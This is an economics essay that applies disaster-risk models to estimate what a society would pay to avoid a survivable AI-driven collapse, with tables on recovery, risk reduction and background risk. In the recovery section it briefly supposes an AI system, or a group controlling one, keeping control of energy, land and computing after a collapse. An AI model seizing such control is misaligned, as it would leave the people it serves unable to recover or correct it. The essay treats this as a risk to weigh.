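Barro's formula implies that avoiding only his ten collapses of 45 percent or more is worth about 11 percent of output a year at a risk aversion of γ = 3, counting the gain in average growth. Pindyck and Wang, with nearly the same risk aversion, find that ruling out every loss above 35 percent is worth 0.1 percent. The gap comes from the exponent α, which is 23 in Pindyck and Wang and about 4 in Barro and Jin's fit to the severe collapses.

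Pindyck and Wang considered their distribution close to Barro and Jin's, but they compared averages over different ranges of losses. Their own average, 13.7 percent, is for shocks above 10 percent. The average they compared it with, about 14 percent, is what one of Barro and Jin's exponents, 6.27, implies for losses of every size. Barro and Jin's data start at about 10 percent, and above that threshold the same exponent gives an average loss of 22 percent, which matches the historical record.

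The estimate of α also rests on very little information about large losses. It comes from the shape of monthly returns over six decades without a catastrophe. Those returns contain plenty of evidence on small shocks, and the assumption of a single power law extends it to shocks ten times as large. Barro and Jin had found that a single power law did not fit past collapses. Pindyck and Wang reply that investors know the true odds and price them in, so a catastrophe need not appear in the data. That defends using the equity premium to find γ, but they estimate α from the returns that actually occurred. Rietz had already raised the problem of records that happen to contain no crash, and here a single crash of 50 percent would have changed the skewness and kurtosis a great deal.

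If their distribution held for all the countries in Barro's sample, we would expect about 0.002 collapses of 45 percent or more in a century, but there were ten. All ten are from World War II, so they are closer to one observation than to ten, but even one would be very surprising. The low figures for deep losses could still be right for the post-war United States if it is much safer than other countries have been. But they are a weak guide to a new kind of danger that investors had no reason to price into stocks between 1947 and 2008.

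Pindyck and Wang's γ of 3.07 is close to Barro's estimate but does not independently confirm it. In their model, about 5.6 points of the 6.6 percent equity premium come from continuous fluctuations (γσ² = 3.07 × 0.1355²) and only about one point from sudden shocks. A low γ is enough because they assume that consumption is as volatile as the stock market. With consumption's actual volatility of 2 percent, the same term would be about 0.1 percent, and most of the premium would again be unexplained, which is the equity premium puzzle.

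### Several catastrophes at once

Barro's figures are for removing all disasters together, but a government usually decides about one danger at a time. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that the values of avoiding each danger separately cannot simply be added up.

Their simplest example has two dates and two catastrophes. Consumption today is 1. Each catastrophe is certain to halve consumption at the later date unless someone averts it, so consumption falls to a quarter if both strike. With γ = 2 and no discounting, welfare is −(1/C₀ + 1/C₁), where C₀ and C₁ are consumption now and later. Doing nothing gives −(1 + 4) = −5.

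If the society gives up a share w of consumption at both dates to avert one catastrophe, its welfare is −(1 + 2)/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 40 percent. If it averts both, its welfare is −(1 + 1)/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 60 percent. Averting either catastrophe alone is therefore worth 40 percent of consumption, but averting both is worth 60 percent rather than the sum of 80 percent.

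The total is lower for two reasons. After paying 40 percent to avert the first catastrophe, the society values averting the second as a share of the remaining 60 percent. The second would also do less harm once the first is averted, because it would cut consumption from 1 to a half rather than from a half to a quarter, where each unit lost hurts more. Averting the second is therefore worth a third of what remains, or 20 percent of the original amount.

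Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can give the wrong answer when a society could avert more than one catastrophe. Suppose there are two, each costs 35 percent of consumption to avert, and the society would give up 40 percent to avert either one alone. Both projects pass the usual test, but welfare is higher if the society averts one (−4.62) than if it averts both (−4.73), so it should avert only one.

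For catastrophes that strike at random and can recur, Martin and Pindyck found a general rule. If averting catastrophe i is worth a share w_i of consumption and costs a share τ_i, define

B_i = (1 − w_i)^(1−γ) − 1 and K_i = (1 − τ_i)^(1−γ) − 1

The benefits B_i of different projects add up, while the costs multiply. The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the B_i) / (product of the (1 + K_i))

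Suppose that γ = 3 and that a society would pay 60 percent of consumption to avert one catastrophe and 20 percent to avert another. The benefits of averting them are 5.25 and 0.56, and the sum corresponds to a willingness to pay 61.7 percent for both. Once the society has averted the larger catastrophe, averting the smaller one is worth only about 4 percent of remaining consumption. Starting with the worst catastrophe and working down the list can also be a mistake. In another of the paper's examples, the best choice is to avert two medium-sized catastrophes but not the largest, which costs too much to avert.

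Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven real dangers. They describe the inputs as rough, and several are little more than expert guesses. For catastrophes that kill people, they converted the deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption, at a rate of at least five to one.

| Catastrophe | Chance per year | Average loss | Cost of averting it | Worth at γ = 2 | Worth at γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
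| Severe pandemic | 2% | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.4% | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4% | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% |
| Bioterrorism | 4% | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Floods | 17% | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Storms | 14% | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Earthquakes | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| All seven | | | | 33.9% | 44.2% |

At γ = 4, the values of averting each catastrophe separately add up to 91 percent of consumption, twice what the society would pay to avert all seven. Every project is worth more than it costs, yet the society should not undertake them all. At γ = 2 it should leave out climate and earthquakes, while at γ = 4 it should avert the climate catastrophe but leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Averting a climate catastrophe is worth almost the same as averting bioterrorism at γ = 2, but more than twice as much at γ = 4,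 because a climate catastrophe is rarer and far more severe.

The rule also covers policies that only reduce the probability of a catastrophe. A policy that lowers the probability by some fraction provides the same fraction of the benefit B. At γ = 4, halving the chance of a severe pandemic is worth about 21 percent of consumption, two thirds of the value of eliminating it.

The gap between the sum of the separate values and the value of averting all the catastrophes together depends on Martin and Pindyck's choice of power utility. With the Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences of Barro's 2009 model, γ still determines how much averting each catastrophe is worth, but θ replaces it in the exponent of the adding-up rule. At Barro's θ of 0.5, the values nearly add up. Halving the disaster probability is worth about 12 percent of output, and eliminating it is worth 24 percent. If the elasticity of intertemporal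 substitution (1/θ) is 1 or higher, it also no longer follows that a society should sometimes pass up a worthwhile project, because averting one catastrophe doesn't reduce the value of averting the next as a share of remaining consumption. The elasticity hardly affects the value of averting a single catastrophe, but it largely determines whether a society that already spends heavily on preventing pandemics and wars should spend less on preventing a new danger.

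## Willingness to pay to avoid a survivable AI collapse: a worked calculation

A literature search found no published estimate of what a society would pay to avoid an AI-driven collapse that people survive, so the calculations below are original illustrations. They use Barro's formulas and the values of γ discussed above, but the probabilities of a collapse are assumptions, not forecasts.

The closest published model is in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), by Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline. It considers an AI breakthrough that raises total consumption by half but also halves the share going to ordinary households, which leaves them 25 percent poorer. The model uses a γ of 4 but is meant to explain the high prices of AI stocks. The nearest it comes to willingness to pay is an example in which households with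 a γ of 10 would accept a permanent 1 percent cut in consumption to stop AI development, even though a breakthrough is more than twice as likely to help them as to hurt them. The harmful breakthrough differs from a collapse because total output rises, so the winners could in principle compensate the losers.

Wachter and Wachter (2026) also apply the mathematics of rare events to AI, but their rare events are booms, each of which multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. *The Economics of p(doom)* and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* examine how much a society should give up to be safe from AI, but they deal with the risk of death rather than poverty.

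### A one-off collapse

The simplest case is a single gamble. With probability π, AI causes an immediate collapse that lowers consumption in every future year by a fraction b of what it would have been. With probability 1 − π, AI never causes a collapse.

Under power utility, multiplying consumption in every year by the same factor k multiplies total welfare by k^(1−γ). If U is welfare without any AI risk, then welfare with the risk is

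[1 − π + π(1−b)^(1−γ)] × U

If the society instead gives up a share w of its consumption forever and the risk disappears, its welfare is

(1 − w)^(1−γ) × U

Willingness to pay is the w that makes these equal:

w = 1 − [1 − π + π(1−b)^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ))

At γ = 1 the formula becomes w = 1 − (1−b)^π.

U cancels, so the formula does not depend on the discount rate or the growth rate. It also does not depend on the risk of ordinary wars and depressions, as long as these have the same probability and take the same fraction of consumption whether or not AI has already caused a collapse. The formula also holds for Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, because the gamble is settled at once and only risk aversion matters, not how readily people shift consumption between years.

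For example, with a 10 percent chance of losing half of consumption and γ = 4, (1−b)^(1−γ) is 0.5^(−3), or 8. The bracket is 0.9 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7, and 1.7^(−1/3) is 0.838, so the society would give up 16.2 percent of its consumption every year.

The table gives the results for four sizes of collapse. A loss of 29 percent is the average in Barro's twentieth-century data, and 64 percent is the largest. A loss of 90 percent is far outside the historical record.

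| Chance of collapse | | b = 29% | b = 50% | b = 64% | b = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Average loss (πb) | 2.9% | 5.0% | 6.4% | 9.0% |
| 10% | w at γ = 1 | 3.4% | 6.7% | 9.7% | 20.6% |
| 10% | w at γ = 2 | 3.9% | 9.1% | 15.1% | 47.4% |
| 10% | w at γ = 3 | 4.6% | 12.3% | 22.7% | 69.7% |
| 10% | w at γ = 4 | 5.4% | 16.2% | 31.0% | 78.5% |
| 10% | w at γ = 6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 43.5% | 84.2% |
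| 1% | Average loss (πb) | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 1% | w at γ = 4 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 55.0% |

A society that cared only about averages would pay the average loss, πb. A society with γ = 4 would pay 1.8 times that to avoid a collapse of 29 percent, 3.2 times to avoid one of 50 percent and 4.8 times to avoid one of 64 percent. With γ = 1 it would pay only 1.2 to 1.5 times the average loss across the same cases. The long dispute over risk aversion therefore matters fairly little if an AI collapse would be about as bad as a typical past disaster, since willingness to pay is then between 3 and 7 percent for every γ from 1 to 6. It matters a great deal if the collapse would be as deep as Germany's or Greece's in World War II, because the range is then 10 to 44 percent.

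Willingness to pay falls less than proportionally when the collapse becomes less likely. Cutting π from 10 to 1 percent divides w by about nine for the shallowest collapse, by about seven for a 50 percent loss and by only 1.4 for a 90 percent loss. The results in the last column hold only if power utility still describes people who have lost nearly everything, and no asset-price data can confirm that it does.

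The formula also assumes that the collapse would happen immediately. If the gamble came in ten years but the society began paying today, the society would have ten safe years whether or not it paid, so it would be willing to pay less. With Barro's baseline intertemporal elasticity of 2 and price–dividend ratio of 20.7, the 16.2 percent in the worked example drops to about 10 percent.

### A range of possible losses

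Nobody knows how large an AI collapse would be, so a single b is artificial. One can replace (1−b)^(1−γ) in the formula with its average over many possible sizes. For the 60 collapses in Barro's data, Barro gives this average as 4.05 at γ = 4. A 10 percent chance of a collapse drawn at random from that list is then worth

w = 1 − (0.9 + 0.1 × 4.05)^(−1/3) = 8.5 percent

This is well above the 5.4 percent for a collapse of exactly the average size, because the list includes some much deeper collapses. A collapse of exactly 37 percent would give the same result. With lower risk aversion, willingness to pay falls to about 6 percent at γ = 3 and a little under 4 percent at γ = 1.

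Willingness to pay depends heavily on which past collapses an AI collapse would resemble. At γ = 4, it would be about 23 percent if the AI collapse were like one of the ten worst, whose declines averaged 55 percent, and about 4 percent if it were like one of the other 50.

### A lasting hazard

Modelling collapse as a one-off gamble makes sense if the danger is temporary, for instance if the risk is concentrated in the years when very capable systems are new and poorly controlled. But each new generation of AI might bring new dangers, and a society that has recovered from one collapse could suffer another. Martin and Pindyck similarly suggest that a climate catastrophe might happen only once, while a pandemic or a nuclear attack could happen repeatedly.

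To represent a lasting danger, suppose that AI adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of disaster forever, raising p from 1.7 to 2.7 percent, and that AI disasters have the same size distribution as past ones. Barro's welfare formula then applies. At γ = 4, the extra hazard lowers the risk-adjusted growth rate h by

0.01/3 × (4.05 − 1) = about 1.0 percentage point

With an elasticity of 2, this reduces the price–dividend ratio V from 20.7 to 18.7. The society would accept a cut in output to (18.7/20.7)², or 82 percent, of its former level to return to the old risk. Removing the AI hazard is therefore worth about 18 percent of output a year, or about 11 percent if γ = 3.

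The 18 percent includes the gain in average growth. With average growth held fixed, the figure would be about 13.5 percent.

A hazard of one percentage point a year gives about a 10 percent chance of at least one AI collapse within ten years, the same as in the one-off case. Yet removing it is worth 18 percent of output, more than twice the 8.5 percent for the one-off gamble with the same size distribution, because the hazard continues after the first decade. The chance of at least one collapse rises to 39 percent after 50 years and 63 percent after 100, and losses from repeated collapses accumulate, although later years count for less. At a price–dividend ratio of about 21, all future consumption is worth about 21 years of consumption at today's level, so a permanent hazard of one percentage point a year is roughly equivalent to a single 21 percent chance of collapse.

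If the same hazard ended after ten years, removing it would be worth 7.7 percent, close to the one-off figure. Anyone applying these models to AI therefore has to decide whether the danger will pass, a choice that changes the answer even more than lowering γ from 4 to 3.

Unlike in the one-off case, other disasters, which Martin and Pindyck call background risk, now affect the result. In their two-date example, a society facing two catastrophes would pay 40 percent to avert one of them, but only 33 percent if it faced that one alone. The other catastrophe leaves less consumption to lose but makes each lost unit more valuable, and under power utility with γ above 1, the higher value per unit outweighs the smaller loss.

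Background risk can raise or lower the value of removing the AI hazard. With power utility and γ = 4, removing it would be worth about 11 percent of output if AI were the only source of disasters, but about 28 percent if the historical 1.7 percent risk of other disasters were also present. With an elasticity of 2, the value instead falls from 21 percent without other disasters to 18 percent with them. Economists who agree about risk aversion could therefore still disagree about whether background risk justifies spending more or less on AI safety.

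### Recovery

All these figures assume permanent losses. Pindyck and Wang note that recoveries would lower their own estimates, and Nakamura and colleagues found that countries regain about half of what they lose in a typical disaster. Suppose an AI collapse halves consumption but half of the loss is later regained, leaving a permanent loss of 25 percent. Ignoring the transition years, the willingness to pay to avoid a 10 percent chance of this collapse at γ = 4 drops from 16.2 to 4.2 percent. Halving the permanent loss reduces willingness to pay by about three quarters because each further percentage point of lost consumption does more harm than the one before.

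But 4.2 percent is too low, since people would live through the bad years before the recovery. In the next table, consumption stays at half its normal level for some time and then jumps to three quarters of normal. The calculation uses an elasticity of 2 and weights the years with V = 20.7.

| After a 50 percent collapse | w at γ = 4 | w at γ = 6.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the loss regained at once | 4.2% | 5.7% |
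| Half regained after 5 years | 5.9% | 8.6% |
| Half regained after 10 years | 7.6% | 11.5% |
| Half regained after 20 years | 10.4% | 16.5% |
| No recovery | 16.2% | 26.1% |

The speed of recovery matters almost as much as its extent. Measures that help an economy recover sooner, such as spare transformers or offline copies of payment records, would have considerable value even if they did nothing to prevent the collapse.

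The right-hand column is there because estimates of γ depend on assumptions about recovery. The values of 3 to 4 assume permanent losses, while the 6.4 that Nakamura and colleagues found allows for recovery. Combining their recoveries with Barro's γ understates willingness to pay, because it includes recovery but leaves out the higher risk aversion estimated with it. With a ten-year wait, using their γ as well gives 11.5 percent instead of 7.6, so recovery lowers the original 16.2 percent by less than a third.

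### Reducing the risk instead of removing it

No policy is likely to eliminate the danger of an AI collapse. For a policy that lowers the probability of a one-off collapse from π₀ to π₁, the formula becomes

w = 1 − {[1 − π₀ + π₀(1−b)^(1−γ)] / [1 − π₁ + π₁(1−b)^(1−γ)]}^(1/(1−γ))

With γ = 4 and a 50 percent loss, cutting the chance of collapse from 10 to 5 percent is worth 7.4 percent of consumption, and cutting it from 5 percent to zero is worth 9.5 percent. Going from 1 percent to zero is worth 2.2 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for going from 10 to 9.

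People pay less for the first half of a risk reduction than for the second because they are still in danger afterwards. If the collapse happens anyway, they have to keep paying out of half their former consumption. This effect makes a partial reduction worth less than its proportional share of the total. Martin and Pindyck found the opposite for catastrophes that can recur, because reducing the risk then also makes a second collapse less likely to strike people already made poor by the first. For the lasting AI hazard with an elasticity of 2, the two effects nearly cancel, and halving the hazard is worth 9.3 percent of output, about half of the 18 percent for removing it.

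A policy can also make the collapse less severe. In the one-off example, limiting the loss to 40 percent instead of 50 is worth 7.1 percent of consumption, nearly as much as halving the probability. Limiting it to 29 percent is worth 11.5 percent. At γ = 1, halving the probability is worth 3.4 percent, while limiting the loss to 40 percent is worth only 1.8 percent. The case for resilience over prevention therefore depends on fairly high risk aversion.

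### From willingness to pay to spending

A willingness to pay of 16 percent is the largest share of its consumption that a society should be willing to give up to avoid the collapse, not the share it should spend on AI safety. Pindyck and Wang describe willingness to pay as a "reservation price", the highest price a buyer would accept. *Environmental Catastrophes*, which develops a simple model for similar calculations about the environment, describes its results as upper bounds on what societies should be willing to spend on countermeasures.

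*Projects to Avoid Catastrophes* (Pindyck 2013) distinguishes the market value of a guarantee against a catastrophe from what the protection would actually cost and what the society would be willing to pay for it, and these can differ widely. In one of the paper's examples, the economy grows by 2 percent a year, the safe interest rate is 1 percent, and each year brings a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that would take 30 percent of consumption. A guarantee covering the next 50 years has a market value of 39 percent of consumption. But a society with a risk aversion of 2 would be worse off if it paid that much, and Pindyck's formulas imply that it would pay at most about 4 percent. The 39 percent depends only on the gap between growth and the interest rate, so it would be the same however severe the catastrophe.

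If a project were certain to remove the danger at a known cost, the society should fund it if that cost is below the society's willingness to pay, and should spend only what the project costs. For example, if the society is willing to pay 16 percent of consumption and the project costs 1 percent, the society should spend 1 percent.

AI safety is a harder case because more spending would presumably reduce the risk gradually, and each additional dollar would probably reduce it by less than the one before. Spending is at its best level when one more dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of risk reduction. In the one-off example with γ = 4, a 50 percent loss and a 10 percent chance of collapse, the first 1 percent of consumption is worth spending only if it lowers the chance of collapse by at least about 0.7 percentage points.

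To see how much spending this could justify, suppose that every additional share H of consumption halves whatever risk remains. A society that permanently spends a share s then faces a probability of π(s) = 10% × 2^(−s/H). It should choose s to maximize

(1 − s) × [1 − π(s) + π(s)(1−b)^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ))

The results are:

| Share of consumption needed to halve the remaining risk (H) | Best level of spending | Chance of collapse that remains |
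|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 0 | 10% |

Willingness to pay to remove the whole risk is 16.2 percent of consumption in every row, but the best level of spending is never more than about 6.5 percent for any value of H. Spending is highest when safety work is moderately effective, because a small budget removes nearly all the risk when the work is very effective, and the society does better to accept the risk when the work is very ineffective. A low safety budget could therefore be right for either reason, and a high willingness to pay cannot be used to tell which one applies.

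The relation between spending and AI risk is unknown and may not follow this pattern. Early research might reveal which dangers are serious and make later spending more effective. The first dollars would then be worth more than their direct effect on the risk. Some protection may need little money but considerable delay, such as waiting to deploy a system until someone has tested it. People then lose consumption by getting the technology later, and that loss belongs in s just as a research budget does.

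These percentages are shares of consumption that society would give up forever, but a government would probably spend most heavily while the danger is greatest. For a 1 percent chance of losing half of consumption at γ = 4, giving up 2.2 percent forever is equivalent to giving up about 3.6 percent a year for 20 years.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* makes a similar conversion for the risk of death. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. The paper concludes that with the risk spread over two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, but only if it is effective enough.

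The figures here leave out deaths, so a collapse that also killed many people would justify more spending at the same level of effectiveness.

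## Whether an AI collapse would resemble past disasters

How much a society should pay to avoid an AI collapse depends on how deep the collapse would be, and most of the depths in the calculations above come from wars and depressions. These are a reasonable starting point because nobody has measured any other distribution of large economic losses. Pindyck and Wang tried to infer one from stock returns, but it made deep losses implausibly rare. The historical disasters also had very different causes, including bombing, foreign occupation, bank failures, debt crises, revolutions and the end of communism, yet one pair of power-law curves fits Barro and Jin's 99 consumption disasters well. If each cause had its own typical loss, the distribution would probably look lumpier, although 99 events are too few to be sure.

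A list of past disasters compiled in 1938 would have been a poor guide to the next one. A researcher studying Barro's 35 countries would have found no fall in GDP per person above 36 percent. Within eight years, ten of those countries had lost between 45 and 64 percent of their GDP per person. Russia had already suffered a deeper fall, but it is not among the 35.

Pindyck and Wang give the later example of nuclear war with the Soviet Union, the catastrophe Americans had most reason to fear for about forty years after 1950. The Defense Department and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied how likely such a war was and what it would do, but they had no earlier nuclear wars to use as evidence. How useful history is for studying an AI collapse therefore depends on how the collapse would happen.

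### Routes to a survivable collapse

The broadest recent survey of such routes comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The experts rated AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities in AI systems, and the concentration of power among the most severe. MIT Sloan's account of the study gives hacking, the design of biological weapons and the use of autonomous weapons as examples.

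The panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe without further safeguards was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks, and 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities. These figures are unsuitable as values of the probability π in the formulas above, because Saeri and colleagues count a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. That is less than 0.1 percent of annual world output, which is well over $100 trillion. A 10 percent fall in output, the lowest threshold in the disaster literature, would be more than a hundred times larger.

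A million deaths also count as a catastrophe in the study, as do harms such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. American policymakers value a life at $10 million, so a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not match one another and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind.

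**Attacks on infrastructure.** Disabling power grids and payment systems would do some of what bombing and occupation did in World War II, when GDP per person in the Netherlands fell by 52 percent. A single attack would probably not cause an economic collapse. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) compared 25 of the largest natural disasters since 1950 with the largest falls in output. Only one disaster, in Iran, coincided with a top economic collapse, and the Iranian revolution probably explains that collapse. Earthquakes and storms also cut off power and transport, but the rest of the country can repair the damage. Attacks would have to be widespread and sustained, as in a war. If they disabled machines without destroying them, recovery could be fairly quick once the attacks stopped.

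History is least useful as a guide to an **engineered pandemic**. Barro names the Black Death and avian flu as possible sources of economic disaster, but the worst pandemic in the data is the influenza of 1918–1920, and its effects are hard to separate from those of World War I. Consumption per person also doesn't count the deaths.

Of the ways AI could cause a collapse, war would most closely resemble past disasters. If AI systems started a conventional war or made one worse, the economic damage would still come from bombing, blockade and occupation, which caused most of the deepest losses on record. A nuclear war would have no precedent, whether or not AI started it.

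One of the study's panellists, quoted in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, mentions fraud, market manipulation and the failure of AI systems as dangers to finance. The nearest precedents for a financial crash caused by AI are the Great Depression and later crises such as Argentina's, where GDP per person fell by 21 percent between 1998 and 2002. No purely economic crisis in Barro's list reduced GDP per person by more than 36 percent, probably because factories and workers survive a crash.

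**Mass displacement of labour.** In the Depression, people who lost their wages spent less, so other people lost their jobs too. AI could start the same spiral, except that machines would be doing the work instead of standing idle as they did then. None of the events in Barro's list is a technological change. PDI's *Modeling ghost GDP*, a working paper from a group that favours wider ownership of companies, estimates the fall in American GDP in four scenarios. The fall ranges from 1.0 percent, with no net job losses but about 16 million people moving into insecure jobs, to 11.5 percent, with unemployment at 20 percent. The largest fall would only just count as a disaster.

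The amount a society would pay to avoid a collapse depends a good deal on the choice of precedent. With γ = 4, it would pay 1.4 percent of its consumption to avoid a 10 percent chance of permanently losing 11.5 percent, as in PDI's worst scenario. It would pay 3.2 percent if the loss were 21 percent, the average fall in consumption during the Depression, and 7.1 percent if the loss were 34 percent, the average for World War II.

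### Recovery without outside help

Many countries avoided collapse even in the worst disasters of the twentieth century. Of the 35 countries in Barro's sample, 19 got through the Depression and 17 got through World War II without losing 15 percent of GDP per person. The 18 wartime collapses averaged 42 percent. If the other countries are counted as zero, the average loss across all 35 was about 22 percent in the war and 11 percent in the Depression. A fall of 29 percent in every country at once would be an ordinary disaster for any one of them, but the average loss would be larger than in any disaster they have gone through together.

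Unharmed countries can trade with damaged ones and help them rebuild. The American economy grew during World War II, and the United States then paid for part of Western Europe's reconstruction. A worldwide collapse would leave no unharmed country to do this, so recovery would probably be slower. In the earlier example of a 50 percent collapse, willingness to pay rose from 7.6 to 10.4 percent when regaining half the loss took twenty years instead of ten.

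An AI collapse need not be global, since a war or an attack on one country's grid could stay local. The danger is greater if many countries depend on the same systems, or on systems that interact. Another panellist, also quoted by IDM, worried that nobody would know what was going on if 100 or 200 linked AI agents were operating across the United States, Europe and Asia.

Recovery also requires people to regain control of their economy. France made up nearly all of its World War II losses, but only after liberation. If an AI system, or a small group that controlled one, kept control of energy, land and computing after a collapse, the survivors might never be able to rebuild. The closest precedents are revolutions and failed states. In Iran, which Barro mentions but leaves out of the main sample, GDP per person fell by 45 percent between 1976 and 1981.

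Barro's welfare formulas assume that losses are permanent, so they suit this case better than they suit most wars. But they also assume that growth returns to its old rate, and a society that had lost its institutions might grow more slowly. By the 2009 formula, lowering growth by one percentage point forever is as bad as immediately and permanently losing 18 percent of consumption. If a collapse halved consumption and also lowered growth by one percentage point forever, a society with γ = 4 would give up about 25 percent of its consumption to avoid a 10 percent chance of it, compared with 16 percent for the halving alone.

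### Booms and unequal losses

Barro left sudden windfalls out of the model because they hardly affect asset prices when γ is 4. They matter more in a decision about AI, because a society that refuses the technology to avoid a collapse may also give up a boom.

Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of halving consumption forever and a 90 percent chance of multiplying it by G. For γ above 1, a society is better off with AI than without it if

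0.9 × G^(1−γ) + 0.1 × 0.5^(1−γ) < 1

At γ = 4 the second term is 0.8, so G has to be at least 1.65, which means the boom must raise consumption by at least 65 percent to make up for the risk. The required increase is 12.5 percent at γ = 2 and 8 percent at γ = 1, where the logarithm replaces the power. If the chance of collapse is above 12.5 percent, no boom is large enough at γ = 4, because extra consumption is worth so little to people who are already rich.

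If AI doubles consumption when all goes well, a policy that prevents the collapse and keeps the boom is worth about 48 percent of the doubled consumption at γ = 4. Without a boom, preventing the same collapse is worth 16 percent of consumption. Prevention is worth more with a boom because in a collapse people would lose the boom as well as half of what they had before.

A boom in total consumption can also make most people poorer. PDI cites a projection by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, in which GDP grows by 5 to 20 percent a year while unemployment is 10 to 20 percent. The representative agent in a disaster model consumes the average, so this would look like a pure gain.

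Average consumption can be misleading because it can rise even when most people lose. Suppose 100 people each consume one unit, and AI halves the consumption of 90 of them and raises that of the other ten to 7.5 units each. Total consumption rises from 100 to 120, so the representative agent is 20 percent better off. But for someone with γ = 4 who does not know which of the 100 people they will be, the change is as bad as everyone losing 48 percent of their consumption. With γ = 1, the equivalent loss is 34 percent.

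This calculation uses risk aversion to weigh some people's losses against other people's gains. That is an ethical choice, and stock returns cannot show whether it is right. The result also depends on what the losers own, since households with shares in AI companies would lose less. The lists of past disasters are little help here because they use national averages, so they would omit an episode in which most people in a country became much poorer while its total output grew.

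### Losses deeper than any on record

The deepest fall in Barro's list is 64 percent, and the largest in Barro and Jin's data are 68 percent for consumption and 74 percent for GDP. An AI collapse could go deeper, and for very deep losses the one-off formula gives extreme answers. The formula is

w = 1 − [1 − π + π(1−b)^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ))

When γ is above 1, the power 1−γ is negative, so (1−b)^(1−γ) grows without limit as the loss b approaches 100 percent. A small π shrinks this term but does not stop its growth. The whole bracket therefore also grows without limit, and raising it to the negative power 1/(1−γ) brings it toward zero. Willingness to pay, w, then approaches 100 percent of consumption, however unlikely the collapse is. The same happens at γ = 1, where w = 1 − (1−b)^π, but far more slowly. When γ is below 1, w has a limit below 100 percent. At γ = 0.5, for example, a society would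 pay at most 2 percent of consumption to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing everything.

Here is what a society would pay to avoid a collapse with a chance of one in a million:

| Share of consumption lost | w at γ = 1 | w at γ = 2 | w at γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0002% | 0.0009% | 0.03% |
| 99% | 0.0005% | 0.01% | 20.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.0007% | 0.1% | 90.0% |
| 99.99% | 0.0009% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

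The losses in the lower rows are too large for people to survive. American consumer spending is about $170 per person per day, so a 99 percent loss would leave less than $2.

Extending the historical curve to deeper losses does not avoid the problem. With a power-law tail, the average of (1−b)^(1−γ) is finite only if the exponent α is greater than γ − 1. Barro and Jin's estimate of α for consumption, in the form used here, is about 4.2. Nakamura and colleagues found a γ of 6.4, which requires an α above 5.4, so the two estimates together imply that a society should give up everything to avoid any chance of a collapse. At γ = 4, an α of 4.2 gives a finite average, but α must be above 3, and its 95 percent interval starts at about 2.7. Averaging over the possible values of α, with even a small chance that it is 3 or less, again implies that the society should give up everything.

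### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved a more general result of this kind and called it the dismal theorem. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution. If people know its spread, terrible outcomes are so unlikely that an extra unit of future consumption has a finite average value. In practice, people have to estimate the spread from limited data, and it may be larger than they think. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the normal distribution into a Student t distribution, which has a similar shape but fatter tails.

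In those tails, the probability of an outcome falls only as a power of the drop in log consumption, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with the drop. The value eventually rises faster than the probability falls, so the average value is infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it thin enough for the average to be finite. Barro and Jin's averages can be finite because their tail is a power law in consumption itself rather than its logarithm, which makes it much thinner.

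Nordhaus objected that the theorem leads to absurd choices. If a killer asteroid had a 1 in 10^20 chance of hitting the Earth and deflecting it cost $10 trillion, a society with power utility and γ above 1 would pay, even if the chance were far smaller. Real societies accept tiny risks of total ruin when removing them is extremely expensive.

Nordhaus also checked whether real collapses have tails fat enough to cause trouble. Data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 gave an exponent of 4.2, which would cause trouble only at values of γ that Nordhaus considered higher than normal, though several disaster models use such values. For falls of more than 70 percent, the estimated exponent was only 2.4, low enough to push willingness to pay to 100 percent once γ reaches about 3.4. Among collapses that take at least half of consumption, about one in a thousand would take 90 percent or more with an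 exponent of 4.2, compared with about one in fifty with 2.4. The 2.4 estimate is very uncertain, and the most extreme observations behind it all come from Liberia.

Another objection is that the theorem does not require a society to give up everything. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and separately Larry Karp, pointed out that it assigns infinite value to one extra unit of consumption that is certain to arrive in the future. If a society could store food that was sure to survive the collapse, the first tonne would be enormously valuable, but a finite stock would be enough. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replied that few real policies can guarantee a payoff. Most work on AI safety would make a collapse less likely without guaranteeing anything to people who lived through one, so the objection has limited force here too.

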